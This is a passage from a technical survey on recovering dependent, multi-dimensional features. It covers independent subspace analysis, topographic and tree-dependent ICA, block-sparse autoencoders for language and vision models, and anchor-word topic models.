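ICA minimises the first part. The grouping step then assigns the unchanged outputs to groups to maximise the second part. Optimising the parts one after the other may not minimise their difference, because ICA might reduce the first part by combining coordinates from different groups.

#### When the shortcut is guaranteed

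Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, proved that it works under a condition on entropy, H. On whitened data, ICA looks for perpendicular directions whose outputs have the lowest total entropy. The condition is that each group has perpendicular axes whose coordinates u₁, …, u_d satisfy

H(w₁u₁ + … + w_d u_d) ≥ w₁²H(u₁) + … + w_d²H(u_d)

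for all weights whose squares add up to 1. In other words, mixing the coordinates of a group never gives an output with less entropy than the weighted average of the coordinates. Independent coordinates always satisfy this. For dependent ones, Szabó and colleagues give three sufficient conditions:

- The density of the group is constant on ellipses, or on their equivalents in higher dimensions.
- The group has two dimensions, and turning it by 90 degrees leaves its density unchanged.
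- The group has two dimensions, and its coordinates depend on each other only weakly, in a precise sense.

The circle meets the first two conditions, but a triangle shows how the entropy condition can fail. Suppose a group's points are spread evenly over a triangle, as the proportions of three LDA topics are when every α is 1. Whitening makes the triangle equilateral. The entropy of an output then depends only on the triangle's width in that direction, and the triangle is narrowest in three directions, 60 degrees apart. No two of these are perpendicular, so whichever perpendicular axes we choose, at least one of the three directions has less entropy than the weighted average, and the condition fails. The shortcut may still work for such a group, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

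Correlated features in a network would often have similarly lopsided distributions. For example, the strengths of the "animal" and "dog" features are never negative, and "dog" is zero whenever "animal" is. Whitening is therefore unlikely to make their joint distribution elliptical or unchanged by a 90-degree rotation.

#### When algorithms fail

The theorem describes the lowest possible total entropy, which an algorithm may not reach. Theis mixed a two-dimensional group with a single independent source and ran three ICA algorithms 100 times each. As expected, none recovered the original mixing matrix. JADE and Extended Infomax separated the group from the single source, leaving only the components to be grouped, but FastICA did not. This was one small simulation, but it matters for Liu and Han's components, which come from FastICA.

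JADE searches for axes that make a set of matrices of fourth-order statistics as close to diagonal as possible. In axes that separate the groups, entries linking different groups are zero, so each matrix consists of blocks along its diagonal. Theis proved that such axes, if suitably chosen within each group, are a local optimum of this procedure, but there may be other optima.

The shortcut can also increase the error on finite samples. Lahat derived formulas for the expected error of the shortcut and of a method that fits the groups directly, for sources whose variances change over time. Lahat calls the shortcut provably sub-optimal in the abstract, but only conjectures in the introduction that the direct method is always better. Szabó and colleagues, however, report that general ISA algorithms sometimes did worse than ICA followed by grouping. The two findings are compatible because Lahat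 compares the shortcut with the best possible method for a particular model with known group sizes, while many general algorithms have to estimate entropies in several dimensions, which is difficult.

Grouping components after running ICA also cannot restore sources that ICA left out. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, note that images seem to contain more possible components than ICA can return at once. ICA then returns an arbitrary selection that depends on the starting point and may omit some members of a group. They therefore recommend using the dependence between components while estimating them.

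### Choosing the group sizes

Many ISA algorithms need to know the group sizes in advance. Theis instead estimates them from JADE's matrices. The method averages these matrices, sets small entries to zero, and reorders the rows and columns until the remaining entries form blocks. In a test on artificial matrices with 40 dimensions and ten blocks of one to six dimensions, the method recovered every block size despite substantial noise.

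The algorithm was less reliable on 10,000 samples from a mixture of five groups, with sizes 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. It returned sizes 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 because it split one of the two-dimensional groups. Theis found that the results were quite sensitive to the threshold for small entries. Setting it too high splits groups, and setting it too low joins them.

Póczos and colleagues build a graph that connects ICA outputs with lines weighted by the mutual information between each pair. A clustering algorithm then cuts the graph where the lines are weak. In a simulation with ten groups of two to five dimensions, 30 dimensions in all, the method recovered the groups from 30,000 samples. On 4,800 computer-generated images of faces, reduced to 60 dimensions, it found groups that corresponded mostly to the mouth, the eyebrows, the eyes and the outline of the face. The researchers had set the number of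 groups to four, so this experiment didn't test whether the method finds the right number.

Mutual information between pairs can also miss a group. In the earlier collection where each document covered either one or all three of health, insurance and drugs, every pair of topics was independent, so a graph of those three topics would have no lines even though they form a single group. If the data follow the ICA model, making every pair of outputs independent is enough to find the sources. Póczos and colleagues note that this is not true of ISA, but that methods based on pairs seem to work well in many practical cases.

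Sometimes a group of dependent sources has no true size. Lahat used a form of ISA to separate the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, from the emission of our own galaxy. Several physical processes produce the Galactic emission, but their number need not equal the number of dimensions that gives the best separation. Lahat looked for a number of dimensions at which the error from the model became negligible compared with the error from limited data. This rule is reasonable for separating two signals, but it does not determine how many sources each signal contains.

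### Topographic ICA: neighbours instead of groups

If groups are fixed, a source related to two groups has to join one of them, or the two groups have to merge. Topographic ICA arranges the components along a line or on a grid and lets nearby components depend on each other. Each component has its own neighbourhood, and the neighbourhoods overlap.

The dependence takes a particular form called energy correlation. The energy of a component is its square, and two components have correlated energies if

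cov(sᵢ², sⱼ²) = E[sᵢ²sⱼ²] − E[sᵢ²]E[sⱼ²]

is not zero. Topographic ICA assumes that it is positive for neighbours, which means that they tend to be strongly active at the same time, whatever their signs. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a simple example with a shared volume control σ:

sᵢ = zᵢσ and sⱼ = zⱼσ,

where zᵢ and zⱼ have mean 0 and variance 1, and all three variables are independent. The components are uncorrelated, because the signs of zᵢ and zⱼ are unrelated, but the covariance of their energies equals the variance of σ². If σ² is 10 for a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, that covariance is 9.

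Oyama and colleagues found that related components of word embeddings, such as those for DNA and acids, depend on each other, and this dependence is also an energy correlation.

In the full model, each component's σ depends on hidden variables in its neighbourhood, so nearby components share some of them. If a neighbourhood extends one place to each side, components 4 and 5 share hidden variables, while components 4 and 7 share none and are independent. The exact likelihood contains an integral that cannot be solved, so Hyvärinen and colleagues replace it with a simpler lower bound, the average of

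G(e₁) + G(e₂) + … + G(eₙ) + log|det W|,

where W is the estimated inverse of the mixing matrix and eⱼ is the sum of yᵢ² over the components in neighbourhood j. This is the ISA objective with overlapping groups, apart from the last term, which is constant on whitened data. If each component's neighbourhood contains only itself, the model becomes ordinary ICA.

With topographic ICA, researchers don't have to decide which components belong to which group, and they get a map that people can read. They still have to choose the shape and width of the neighbourhoods, and Hyvärinen and colleagues left learning these from data to future work. A fixed grid also gives most components the same number of neighbours, which would suit a hierarchy poorly if "animal" has dozens of children and "dog" has a few.

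Topographic ICA requires every pair of components to be uncorrelated, even neighbours. That is plausible for stripe patterns, whose strengths can be positive or negative. Network features usually have strengths that are never negative, so two features that tend to be active together normally have correlated strengths. Topographic ICA would then distort them just as whitening does in ordinary ICA.

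### Tree-dependent components

Tree-dependent component analysis allows components to be correlated. Bach and Jordan's *Tree-dependent Component Analysis* (posted online in 2013) gives the example of instruments in a piece of music, which depend on each other because they play together. The model links the components in a tree, and two components that are not directly linked depend on each other only through the ones between them.

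For a given tree T, the objective is

I(s₁, …, sₙ) − (sum of I(sᵤ, sᵥ) over the linked pairs in T),

where I is mutual information. It is zero exactly when the tree accounts for all the dependence. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first finds the best tree for the current components, which is the one whose links have the largest total mutual information, and a simple, fast procedure can do this exactly. It then adjusts the components to lower the objective for that tree.

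The method learns from the data which components depend on each other, whereas topographic ICA fixes the pattern beforehand. It never has to estimate a density in more than two dimensions, because its objective can be computed from single components and pairs. GPT-2 Small's 768 components, however, would give 294,528 pairs to compare each time the tree is updated. *Beyond Independent Components* (Bach and Jordan, 2003) also allows several separate trees. Each tree is then a group that is independent of the others, so the method can find groups without knowing their sizes.

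Unlike ISA, this model partly constrains the individual components inside a group. Adding any multiple of its neighbour to a leaf (a component with only one link) leaves the fit unchanged, because the neighbour's value determines exactly how much was added. Bach and Jordan therefore add a penalty on correlation between linked components, which selects the version in which the leaf is uncorrelated with its neighbour.

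The uncorrelated version is wrong for features that really are correlated. In the parent and child example, "animal" is on for 40% of tokens and "dog" for 10%, always together with "animal". If "dog" is a leaf attached to "animal", the uncorrelated version replaces the strength of "dog" with dog − 0.25 × animal. To keep the activations the same, the direction for "animal" must become its true direction plus 0.25 times the direction for "dog", which is close to the mixture that a hedging SAE learns.

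## Do subspace features fit network activations better?

ISA treats several dependent sources as one component. In 2026, researchers began to build SAEs the same way, replacing single latents with small blocks of latents that switch on and off together. In synthetic tests, these SAEs recover multi-dimensional features much better than ordinary SAEs, and in one language model they roughly halved absorption. But training can still split a feature between blocks, and merging separate features that occur together lowers the penalty on active blocks.

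### Circles for days and months

The best-known multi-dimensional features are circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week around one circle in activation space and the months around another. A day's position on its circle is an angle, so recording it along fixed directions takes two numbers, the angle's cosine and sine.

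They found such features by grouping the latents of existing SAEs that have similar decoder directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and looking for groups that do not reduce to simpler parts. A group is reducible if some change of axes splits it into independent parts, as in ISA, or if the activations for some tokens lie in only a lower-dimensional part of it. A pair such as "animal" and "dog" is reducible under the second condition, because "animal" often occurs without "dog".

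Like running ICA and then grouping its outputs, this procedure cannot restore anything that the first step missed or distorted.

Engels and colleagues then gave models calendar problems, such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 prompts for days and 144 for months. At many layers, the circle accounted for the two directions along which the model's representation of the starting day or month varied most. GPT-2 has the circles too but almost always fails these problems, so a circle alone doesn't show that a model calculates with it. The evidence that models use the circles comes from interventions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, moved activations in Mistral-7B around the circles and found that the model's probabilities for day and month names changed accordingly.

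In the small autoencoders that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia words, the months form a circle that also rises and falls along a third direction, so a two-dimensional block would miss part of the pattern.

Dalili and Mahdavi also looked for hidden subspaces in two published SAEs by clustering their decoder directions. For each cluster, they divided the number of latents by the number of dimensions that hold 80% of the variance. The median ratio was 1.67 for Mistral-7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. Perpendicular directions, which share no structure, would give about 1.3, so the Mistral-7B result is weak evidence that its latents divide up larger features.

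### Why single latents split a feature

Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length t that can point anywhere in a plane, and the SAE uses only one latent at a time to represent it. Each latent covers one line through the origin. With N evenly spaced lines, the worst-placed vector is 90/N degrees from the nearest one, which leaves an error of t × sin(90°/N):

| Largest error allowed | Lines needed |
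|---|---|
| 10% of t | 16 |
| 5% of t | 32 |
| 1% of t | 158 |

These counts assume that strengths can be negative. Ordinary SAE latents can't have negative strengths, so an SAE would need about twice as many. If it could use two latents at once, with positive or negative strengths, two perpendicular directions would represent every vector exactly.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. If a feature has d dimensions and the SAE can use only k latents for it at a time, with k less than d, then keeping the worst error below ε requires at least

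N ≥ C × (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

latents, where C is a constant that does not depend on ε. The proof compares areas. Each set of k latents spans a flat space of at most k dimensions, and the points of the sphere within ε of that space occupy an area of at most a constant times (ε/t)^(d−k). There are at most kNᵏ such sets. They must cover the whole feature between them, so Nᵏ × (ε/t)^(d−k) cannot fall below a fixed value.

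The theorem describes how fast the number grows, not the number itself. Reducing the allowed error by a factor of 10 multiplies the bound by these amounts:

| Dimensions of the feature | One latent at a time | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | No growth | No growth |
| 3 | 100 | 3.2 | No growth |
| 6 | 100,000 | 100 | 10 |

The theorem assumes that the feature fills a patch of the sphere in its subspace, and many proposed examples do not. A helix spans three dimensions but is only a curve, so the number of single latents needed to represent it grows like t/ε, not (t/ε)². If the twelve months were twelve exact points, twelve latents would represent them without error.

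An SAE also has no fixed k for each feature, only a total number of active latents that it can divide unevenly among features. Dalili and Mahdavi tested what happens when this total shrinks, using sums of four features drawn from 256 with known subspaces. With 64 latents active, a Top-k SAE used about twice as many latents for each feature as the feature had dimensions (8 for four dimensions and 32 for sixteen). This is hardly splitting, because latents that cannot go negative must come in pairs to cover an axis, one for each direction.

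With 32 latents active, the four-dimensional features still used 8 latents, but the sixteen-dimensional ones used 647, and the SAE explained only 47% of their variance, down from 93%. In this test, features therefore began to split when too few latents could be active, and the largest split first.

#### The L1 penalty also encourages splitting

Even with no limit on the number of latents, an SAE can lower its L1 penalty by adding latents within a subspace it can already reconstruct. One latent for a combination incurs a smaller penalty than two latents active together, as with the diagonal latent in the opening section.

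Dalili and Mahdavi define the loss as half the squared error plus λ times the total strength. They prove that if the feature is spread evenly over the sphere and λ is less than t/√d, adding any new direction within the subspace to a full set of perpendicular directions lowers the average loss. The same incentive causes absorption. The penalty is lower when one latent represents a combination, whether the combination is a point on a single circular feature or two separate features that happen to be active together.

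The proof assumes that the SAE finds the best strengths for every activation, which a simple encoder may not do. It also doesn't cover Top-k SAEs or show how many extra directions training would add when a limited number of latents must also represent other features.

### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, start from a model of how activations arise. They suppose that each activation is the sum of a few points, each taken from a different curve or surface that lies in a low-dimensional subspace:

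x = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + D_G z_G + noise.

Each block g represents one feature and has b directions, the columns of D_g, and a vector z_g of b strengths. For any one activation, z_g is zero in most blocks. The length of z_g measures how strongly the feature is present, and its direction gives the position within the feature, such as which month it is in a feature for months of the year.

#### Where the penalty comes from

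Fel and colleagues assume that each block is active with probability p. When it is active, its strengths are equally likely to fall anywhere in a ball of volume V. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the most probable strengths minimise

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log((1 − p)V/p).

Once a block is active, its strengths add nothing to the penalty, which removes the reason to add diagonal latents within a subspace. If the length of an active block instead follows an exponential-type distribution, the penalty becomes the group lasso, which is λ times the sum of the block lengths.

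The derivation supports the form of the first penalty better than its size, because it compares the probability that a block is exactly zero with a density for its other values, and a density depends on the units of measurement. If a three-dimensional block is active 1% of the time and the ball has radius 1, the logarithm is 6.0. In units ten times as large, the radius is 0.1 and the logarithm is −0.9, so the penalty would become a reward for activating blocks. In practice, researchers set λ or the number of active blocks themselves.

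The derivation also assumes that blocks are independent. The penalty for activating a month block and a day block together is the same whether or not dates usually mention both. Using blocks shifts the independence assumption of an ordinary SAE from latents to blocks, just as ISA shifts ICA's assumption from sources to groups of sources.

#### Three versions

| Version | Encoder | Selection of blocks |
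|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Learned separately from the decoder | Keep the k longest blocks |
| Grassmannian | Uses the decoder's directions, which are perpendicular within a block | Keep the k longest blocks |
| Group lasso | Learned separately from the decoder | Shorten every block by a threshold and drop any shorter than that |

All three allow negative strengths, because cutting each strength off at zero would confine a block to one corner of its subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE (SASA) resembles the vanilla version but adds a penalty that encourages blocks to use fewer dimensions.

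#### The connection with ISA

If r_g is the length of z_g, the loss of the group-lasso version is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G).

The second term is the total length that Hyvärinen and Hoyer's form of ISA minimises. Fel and colleagues acknowledge this origin. They note that models of complex cells discard the position within a subspace to get a response that doesn't depend on it, while a block-sparse featurizer keeps the position so that researchers can read it.

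Apart from that shared term, the models are quite different. ISA's groups have as many dimensions in total as the data, and it reconstructs the data exactly and rarely sets a group to exactly zero. Fel and colleagues trained models with up to 32,768 blocks on activations with 768 dimensions. Their models reconstruct the activations with some error and set most blocks to zero. They also do not whiten the data, so they can represent blocks that are correlated.

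In exchange, they lose ISA's uniqueness theorem. A weaker guarantee covers the case where we already know the blocks and only need to find out which are active. If μ is the largest cosine between directions from two different blocks, a standard search recovers s active blocks from noiseless data whenever

s < ½(1 + 1/μ).

With ten active blocks, the theorem requires μ to be below 0.053. Dalili and Mahdavi measured overlaps among the 500 most active blocks of a GPT-2 model with ten blocks active at a time. For the median pair, the largest cosine was 0.131, so the model does not satisfy the condition. Recovery may still be possible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

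### Tests on known shapes

Fel and colleagues tested recovery on 128 artificial features in 128 dimensions. Half were straight lines, and the rest were shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of four randomly chosen features. The recovery score is the share of a feature's variance that its best-matching block reconstructs. For the ordinary SAE, they allowed as many latents as the feature had dimensions in place of a block.

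The three block-sparse versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with 0.53 for the SAE and 0.99 for a least-squares fit that used the true subspaces. The data closely follow the block model's assumptions, with almost independent features and no noise, and each method used the best settings found in a search. The test shows that training can find such features when they exist, but it doesn't show that networks contain them.

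In August 2026, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, reported a similar test of the Grassmannian version, with 256 three-dimensional blocks. They also tried to repair ordinary SAEs after training by grouping latents according to how they activate. They ran the test once with independent features and once with features that tended to occur together:

| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
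|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, not grouped | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE latents, first grouping method | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE latents, second grouping method | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Correlation hurt the grouping methods because they grouped latents that were active together, even when those latents belonged to different features. It didn't affect blocks, which is encouraging, but it didn't affect ungrouped SAE latents either. The paper doesn't report how strong the correlations were, and the models had twice as many blocks as features. Hedging should be rare under those conditions, so the test provides little evidence about whether blocks prevent it.

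#### Features still split between blocks

Blocks did not eliminate splitting, even when the features were independent. Some shapes were split across two blocks, and the affected shapes changed from one training run to the next. The two blocks usually held nearly perpendicular parts of the shape rather than different regions of it. Changing the number of blocks did not help. Allowing more active blocks made splitting worse, and with eight active blocks for four features, every feature was split.

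Dalili and Mahdavi proved that, for one feature spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution of their objective uses one block. The proof covers only the best solution for one feature, and Jerpelea and Ananthram's experiments show that training on several features with a similar objective can stop at a different solution.

They propose a selection rule called Tournament Top-K, which considers blocks from longest to shortest and skips any whose subspace noticeably overlaps that of a block already kept. If two blocks come to overlap heavily, the one that has won more often permanently excludes the other. The rule raised the share of well-recovered shapes in the correlated test from 77% to 90%.

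The rule may work less well on a real network. The artificial features have random directions, so a large overlap usually means that two blocks represent the same feature. Prieto and colleagues found that related features can have similar directions, so the rule could suppress a block that represents a separate feature.

### How many dimensions does a concept have?

Larger blocks always reduce reconstruction error, so it cannot be used to choose the block size. Fel and colleagues instead estimated how many bits it takes to record an activation to a given accuracy. Larger blocks leave less of the activation unexplained but require more numbers for each active block. On DINOv3, an image model, the Grassmannian version needed the fewest bits with blocks of two to four dimensions. For the vanilla version, the best size was one (a single latent), two or three dimensions, depending on the settings.

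They also measured how many of its available dimensions each block used. Their measure, the stable rank, is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and b if it is spread evenly over b directions. The average stable rank levelled off between two and four, even for blocks with 16 dimensions.

This result depends on the measure. The same paper also reports effective rank, which gives more weight to weaker directions. By effective rank, 16-dimensional blocks used about ten dimensions in the vanilla and Grassmannian versions, and fewer than three in the group-lasso version. A typical block therefore has two to four strong directions and, in two of the three versions, several weaker ones. The result also varies between networks. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average stable rank of 5.3 for blocks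 of the same size in a robot-control model.

A feature can span more dimensions than the number of quantities it describes. InceptionV1, an older image network, contains neurons that each detect curves in a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues found one block that responds to curves at every orientation. Orientation is a single angle, but as a curve makes one full turn, the block's activity goes around a loop once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. Together, these three planes have six dimensions and account for 89% of the block's variance.

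This is a good case for blocks, because an ordinary SAE divides the same range of orientations among many latents. Another block in DINOv3 tracked the brightness of the sunlight on twelve computer-generated objects as the sun moved. Both examples come from vision, where position, angle and lighting vary smoothly. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be a poor match for language if applied to it directly.

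### Less absorption in a language model

Dalili and Mahdavi's results on GPT-2 Small are more favourable. They compared SASA with three kinds of ordinary SAE, each with 24,576 directions and about 120 active per token. SASA arranged its directions in blocks of six, with 20 blocks active. In one test, they extended the first-letter measure of absorption to ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries and colours. In another, they predicted which member of a family was present from up to six strengths, chosen because they detect that family.

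| | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption, first letters | 21.7% | 11.3% |
| Absorption, concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Correct family member predicted | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-2's performance retained after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Activity predicted from a written description | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The performance lost in reconstruction looks small, but it is 1.3% with blocks instead of 0.3%. Descriptions also predicted the activity of blocks less well, perhaps because one description has to cover everything a block represents.

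The reduction in absorption is less certain than it appears from the table, partly because the first-letter result depends on the settings. With 60 active directions, one ordinary SAE had less absorption than SASA (9.1% against 10.7%). With twice as many directions in total and 120 active, an ordinary SAE also had less. The reduction on concept families was more consistent, but that test treats a whole block as one unit. If one direction in a block takes over from another, it doesn't count as absorption, while the same change between two latents in an ordinary SAE does.

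The ordinary SAEs used as baselines also may not have been well tuned. Of the three kinds, the Matryoshka SAEs had the most first-letter absorption at 120 active directions, whereas Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka training greatly reduced it, though with different models and settings. Unlike the ordinary SAEs, SASA received normalised activations and a gradual start to training.

A test with smaller blocks suggests that the two absorption results have different causes. With blocks of two instead of six, first-letter absorption rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%, so most of the improvement over ordinary SAEs did not require large blocks. But absorption on concept families rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the rate for the best ordinary SAE.

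Interventions on Mistral-7B show that the blocks contain information the model uses. In prompts that repeat a sentence naming a month, the model normally gives month names a total probability of 86%. Removing the part of the activation in the month block's subspace reduced this to 41%, while removing other subspaces of the same size left it at about 85% or more. The remaining 41% suggests that some month information lies outside the block.

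### Does one block hold one concept?

On real images, a concept often spans several blocks. When Jerpelea and Ananthram removed blocks from image models, they had to remove several at once to see the full effect on most features.

Chang and Krutsylo tried to correct this with labelled objects in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026). They used the outlines of objects in training images to choose the starting directions of some blocks, then rewarded one block per category for responding to the object and reconstructing how it differs from its background. In models with 4,096 blocks trained on DINOv3, the share of that difference held by a single block rose from 21% to 43%, but the variance explained fell from 80% to 77%.

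The benefit partly extended to categories with withheld labels. In models with 75 blocks, a single guided block detected 66% of the images containing an object from such a category, compared with 57% for a single unguided block, with false alarms on about 5% of the other images.

AI reviewers also looked at the images that activated each of the 75 blocks most strongly. They found a specific shared meaning in 93% of image pairs for guided blocks and 60% for unguided ones. With only 75 blocks for everything in the images, each unguided block has to cover many subjects, so unguided blocks in a larger model would probably score higher.

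Objects are also an imperfect proxy for features. A network may represent a dog as a combination of fur, legs and a face, in which case no single block should contain the whole dog. The low share held by unguided blocks is therefore not clear evidence of splitting, and guidance may sometimes merge features that the network represents separately.

The robot study gives mixed evidence on whether blocks are better for controlling a model. Its researchers looked for the smallest set of blocks or latents that would redirect a robot arm from one object to another, then tested the set on new scenes. The percentages give the share of the effect of replacing whole activations that the set reproduced:

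| Where they intervened | Blocks used | Effect | SAE latents used | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's name | 2.15 | 84% | 3.50 | 82% |
| The camera image | 20.4 | 85% | 36.3 | 97% |
| The target's location | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98% |

Blocks never required more units than latents did, but each block has three dimensions, and the blocks used more directions than the latents in every row. For the camera image, the blocks also had less effect.

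### Features that merely occur together

A circle of months is one feature with several dimensions. "Animal" and "dog" are two features that depend on each other. The block penalty does not distinguish these cases, and it can favour merging even when two features are independent. Suppose two one-dimensional features are each on for 10% of tokens, and a block has room for both:

| How the pair behaves | Average active blocks if separate | If they share a block |
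|---|---|---|
| Never on together | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Independent | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Each is on for half of the other's tokens | 0.20 | 0.15 |

When two features share a block, the model uses one fewer active block whenever both are on, so merging them is rewarded more as their positive correlation grows. ISA avoids this problem in theory by requiring that no group can be split into independent parts. Block-sparse featurizers have no such requirement, and they are protected mainly by the limited size of each block.

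The experiments show signs of this. Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that represented up to three straight-line features at once. Giving the model blocks of different sizes did not solve the problem, because features settled in blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there. In a synthetic test by Dalili and Mahdavi, blocks matched to one-dimensional features had an average effective rank of 7.1 without the penalty on extra dimensions and 4.2 even with it. The extra dimensions may have held parts of other features.

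Sometimes it is hard to tell whether a block has merged separate features. One SASA block in GPT-2 responds to words for days, months, years and seasons, and each kind of word occupies its own region of the block. The block could represent a single feature for time or four related features.

A block shared by "animal" and "dog" reconstructs both features exactly. It also removes the incentive for absorption, because the penalty on the number of active blocks is the same whether one feature or both are present. But we can't tell from the block which directions inside it belong to "animal" and which to "dog". ISA leaves the same ambiguity inside every group.

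Researchers can still tell the two kinds of block apart by the shape of their points. A circular feature has points at many angles, while a block containing "animal" and "dog" has many points along the line where only "animal" is present. The second condition in Engels and colleagues' test for reducible features detects this difference, and researchers could apply it to each block after training. Dalili and Mahdavi leave finding meaningful axes within a block to future work. Those axes matter most for features that merely occur together, because without them a researcher can tell that the block concerns animals but not how strongly "dog" is present.

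## Can dependent sources be recovered without assuming independence?

A topic model can recover topics however strongly they are correlated, if every topic has a word that no other topic uses. Most other substitutes for independence still require uncorrelated sources. The proofs also assume at least as many dimensions as sources, so they do not cover a network that uses superposition.

ICA resolves the ambiguity in x = As by requiring the sources s to be independent. A method that drops this requirement needs another way to resolve the ambiguity, such as a constraint on the structure of A, a weaker statistical assumption about s, or extra data.

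### Anchor words

In *Learning Topic Models*, Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012) assumed almost nothing about how topics occur together. They instead required each topic to have an anchor word, which has a reasonable probability in that topic and essentially none in any other. Their example is "soccer" for sports. A document that mentions soccer is at least partly about sports, though a document about sports may never mention soccer. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) suggests "gunshot" for crime and "Nasdaq" for finance.

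The method needs only the frequencies of word pairs. Draw two words at random from the same document, and let Q be the table of probabilities for every possible pair. With unlimited documents,

Q = ARAᵀ,

where the columns of A are the topics, and each entry of R is the probability that the two words come from a particular pair of topics. R contains all the correlations between topics, and the theorem requires only that it be invertible. That fails if, for example, two topics always appear in the same ratio. The result therefore covers LDA, the CTM and pachinko allocation alike.

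#### A worked example

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees*, made the method fast enough for large collections. Suppose there are two topics, politics and economics, and only three words. These are the counts for 1,000 pairs:

| First word | Second word "senate" | "inflation" | "budget" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "senate" | 108 | 96 | 96 | 300 |
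| "inflation" | 96 | 192 | 112 | 400 |
| "budget" | 96 | 112 | 92 | 300 |

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Divide each row by its total. The rows become (0.36, 0.32, 0.32) for "senate", (0.24, 0.48, 0.28) for "inflation" and (0.32, 0.373, 0.307) for "budget".
2. Find the anchor words. The row for an anchor word reflects a single topic, and every other row is a weighted average of the anchor rows, so the anchors are the outermost points. The algorithm first picks the row farthest from the origin, "inflation". It then picks the row farthest from the line through the origin and that point, "senate". With more topics, it continues in the same way.
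3. Express the remaining rows as averages of the anchor rows. The row for "budget" is two-thirds of the "senate" row plus one-third of the "inflation" row, so two-thirds of the uses of "budget" come from politics.
4. Work out the topics. Politics accounts for all 300 uses of "senate" and 200 of "budget", so it is 60% "senate" and 40% "budget". Economics accounts for 400 uses of "inflation" and 100 of "budget", so it is 80% "inflation" and 20% "budget".

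The counts also determine R. Both words are "senate" in 10.8% of pairs, so both come from politics in 0.108 / 0.6² = 30% of pairs. If the two topics shared documents less often but stayed equally common overall, the counts would change, though "budget" would still lie at the same point between the two anchors.

The method fails if an anchor isn't pure. If politics also used the word "inflation", the algorithm would still treat that word's row as pure economics, so the economics topic it learned would contain part of politics, which is another case of merging.

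#### What correlation costs

Correlated topics can still be recovered, but correlation increases the number of documents needed. The number that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/γ², where γ is small when R is close to non-invertible. It can also grow as fast as 1/p⁶, where p is the smallest probability of an anchor word in its own topic, so halving p can multiply the number of documents by 64. These guarantees cover the worst case, and fewer documents may be enough in practice.

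Arora and colleagues tested the method on artificial documents generated from 100 topics learned from New York Times articles. They divided the topics into ten groups and correlated the topics within each group. The errors grew with the correlation and shrank with more documents. When the algorithm received the exact Q, correlation made no difference.

Some error remained even with unlimited data, because not every learned topic had an anchor word. When the team gave each topic an artificial anchor word in a related test, that error fell to zero or close to it. On real articles, standard Gibbs sampling predicted unseen text slightly better than the anchor method, whose topics were more coherent but shared more of their top words with one another.

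### Topics without anchor words

Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos (2016), in *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling*, showed that words near the corners can do the work of anchors. With three topics, we can draw each word as a point in a triangle with one topic at each corner. An anchor word sits exactly on a corner. If the corners are empty, many triangles contain all the points, and the method chooses the smallest. Xiao Fu and co-authors had used this idea, known as volume minimisation, to separate signals in 2015. For topics, the method minimises

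|det R|, subject to Q = ARAᵀ,

where the entries of A cannot be negative and each column adds up to 1.

The smallest triangle is the right one if the words are "sufficiently scattered". Roughly, this means that the region enclosed by the words' points must contain the largest circle that fits inside the triangle. Six words can be enough for three topics. Each pair of topics needs two words that the third topic never uses. One must be more than twice as probable in the first topic of the pair as in the second, and the other must be more than twice as probable in the second as in the first. None of the six has to be an anchor word. With only two topics, however, the condition still requires anchor words, and with any number of topics, each topic must have some words it never uses.

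Huang and colleagues tested the method on news articles from ten categories at a time. It correctly sorted 85% of the articles in one collection, compared with 59% for the best anchor method, and 59% in another, compared with 52%. In a test with five categories, an anchor method put "lewinsky" among the top words of three topics, one of them about basketball, while the new method produced topics for five clearly different news stories. But every test article belonged to a single category, so these results provide little evidence of how well the method handles documents that mix correlated topics.

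### Mean independence

Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, asked how far we can weaken ICA's assumption before the mixing matrix stops being identifiable. Their answer is pairwise mean independence:

E(sᵢ | sⱼ) = E(sᵢ) for every pair of different sources.

Knowing one source may tell us how widely another varies, but not whether its average is higher or lower than usual. Suppose two sources are on for 10% of tokens, always at the same time:

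| Values when on | Average of s₂ when s₁ is off | Average of s₂ when s₁ is +1 | Mean independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is +1 or −1 at random | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Both are always +1 | 0 | 1 | No |

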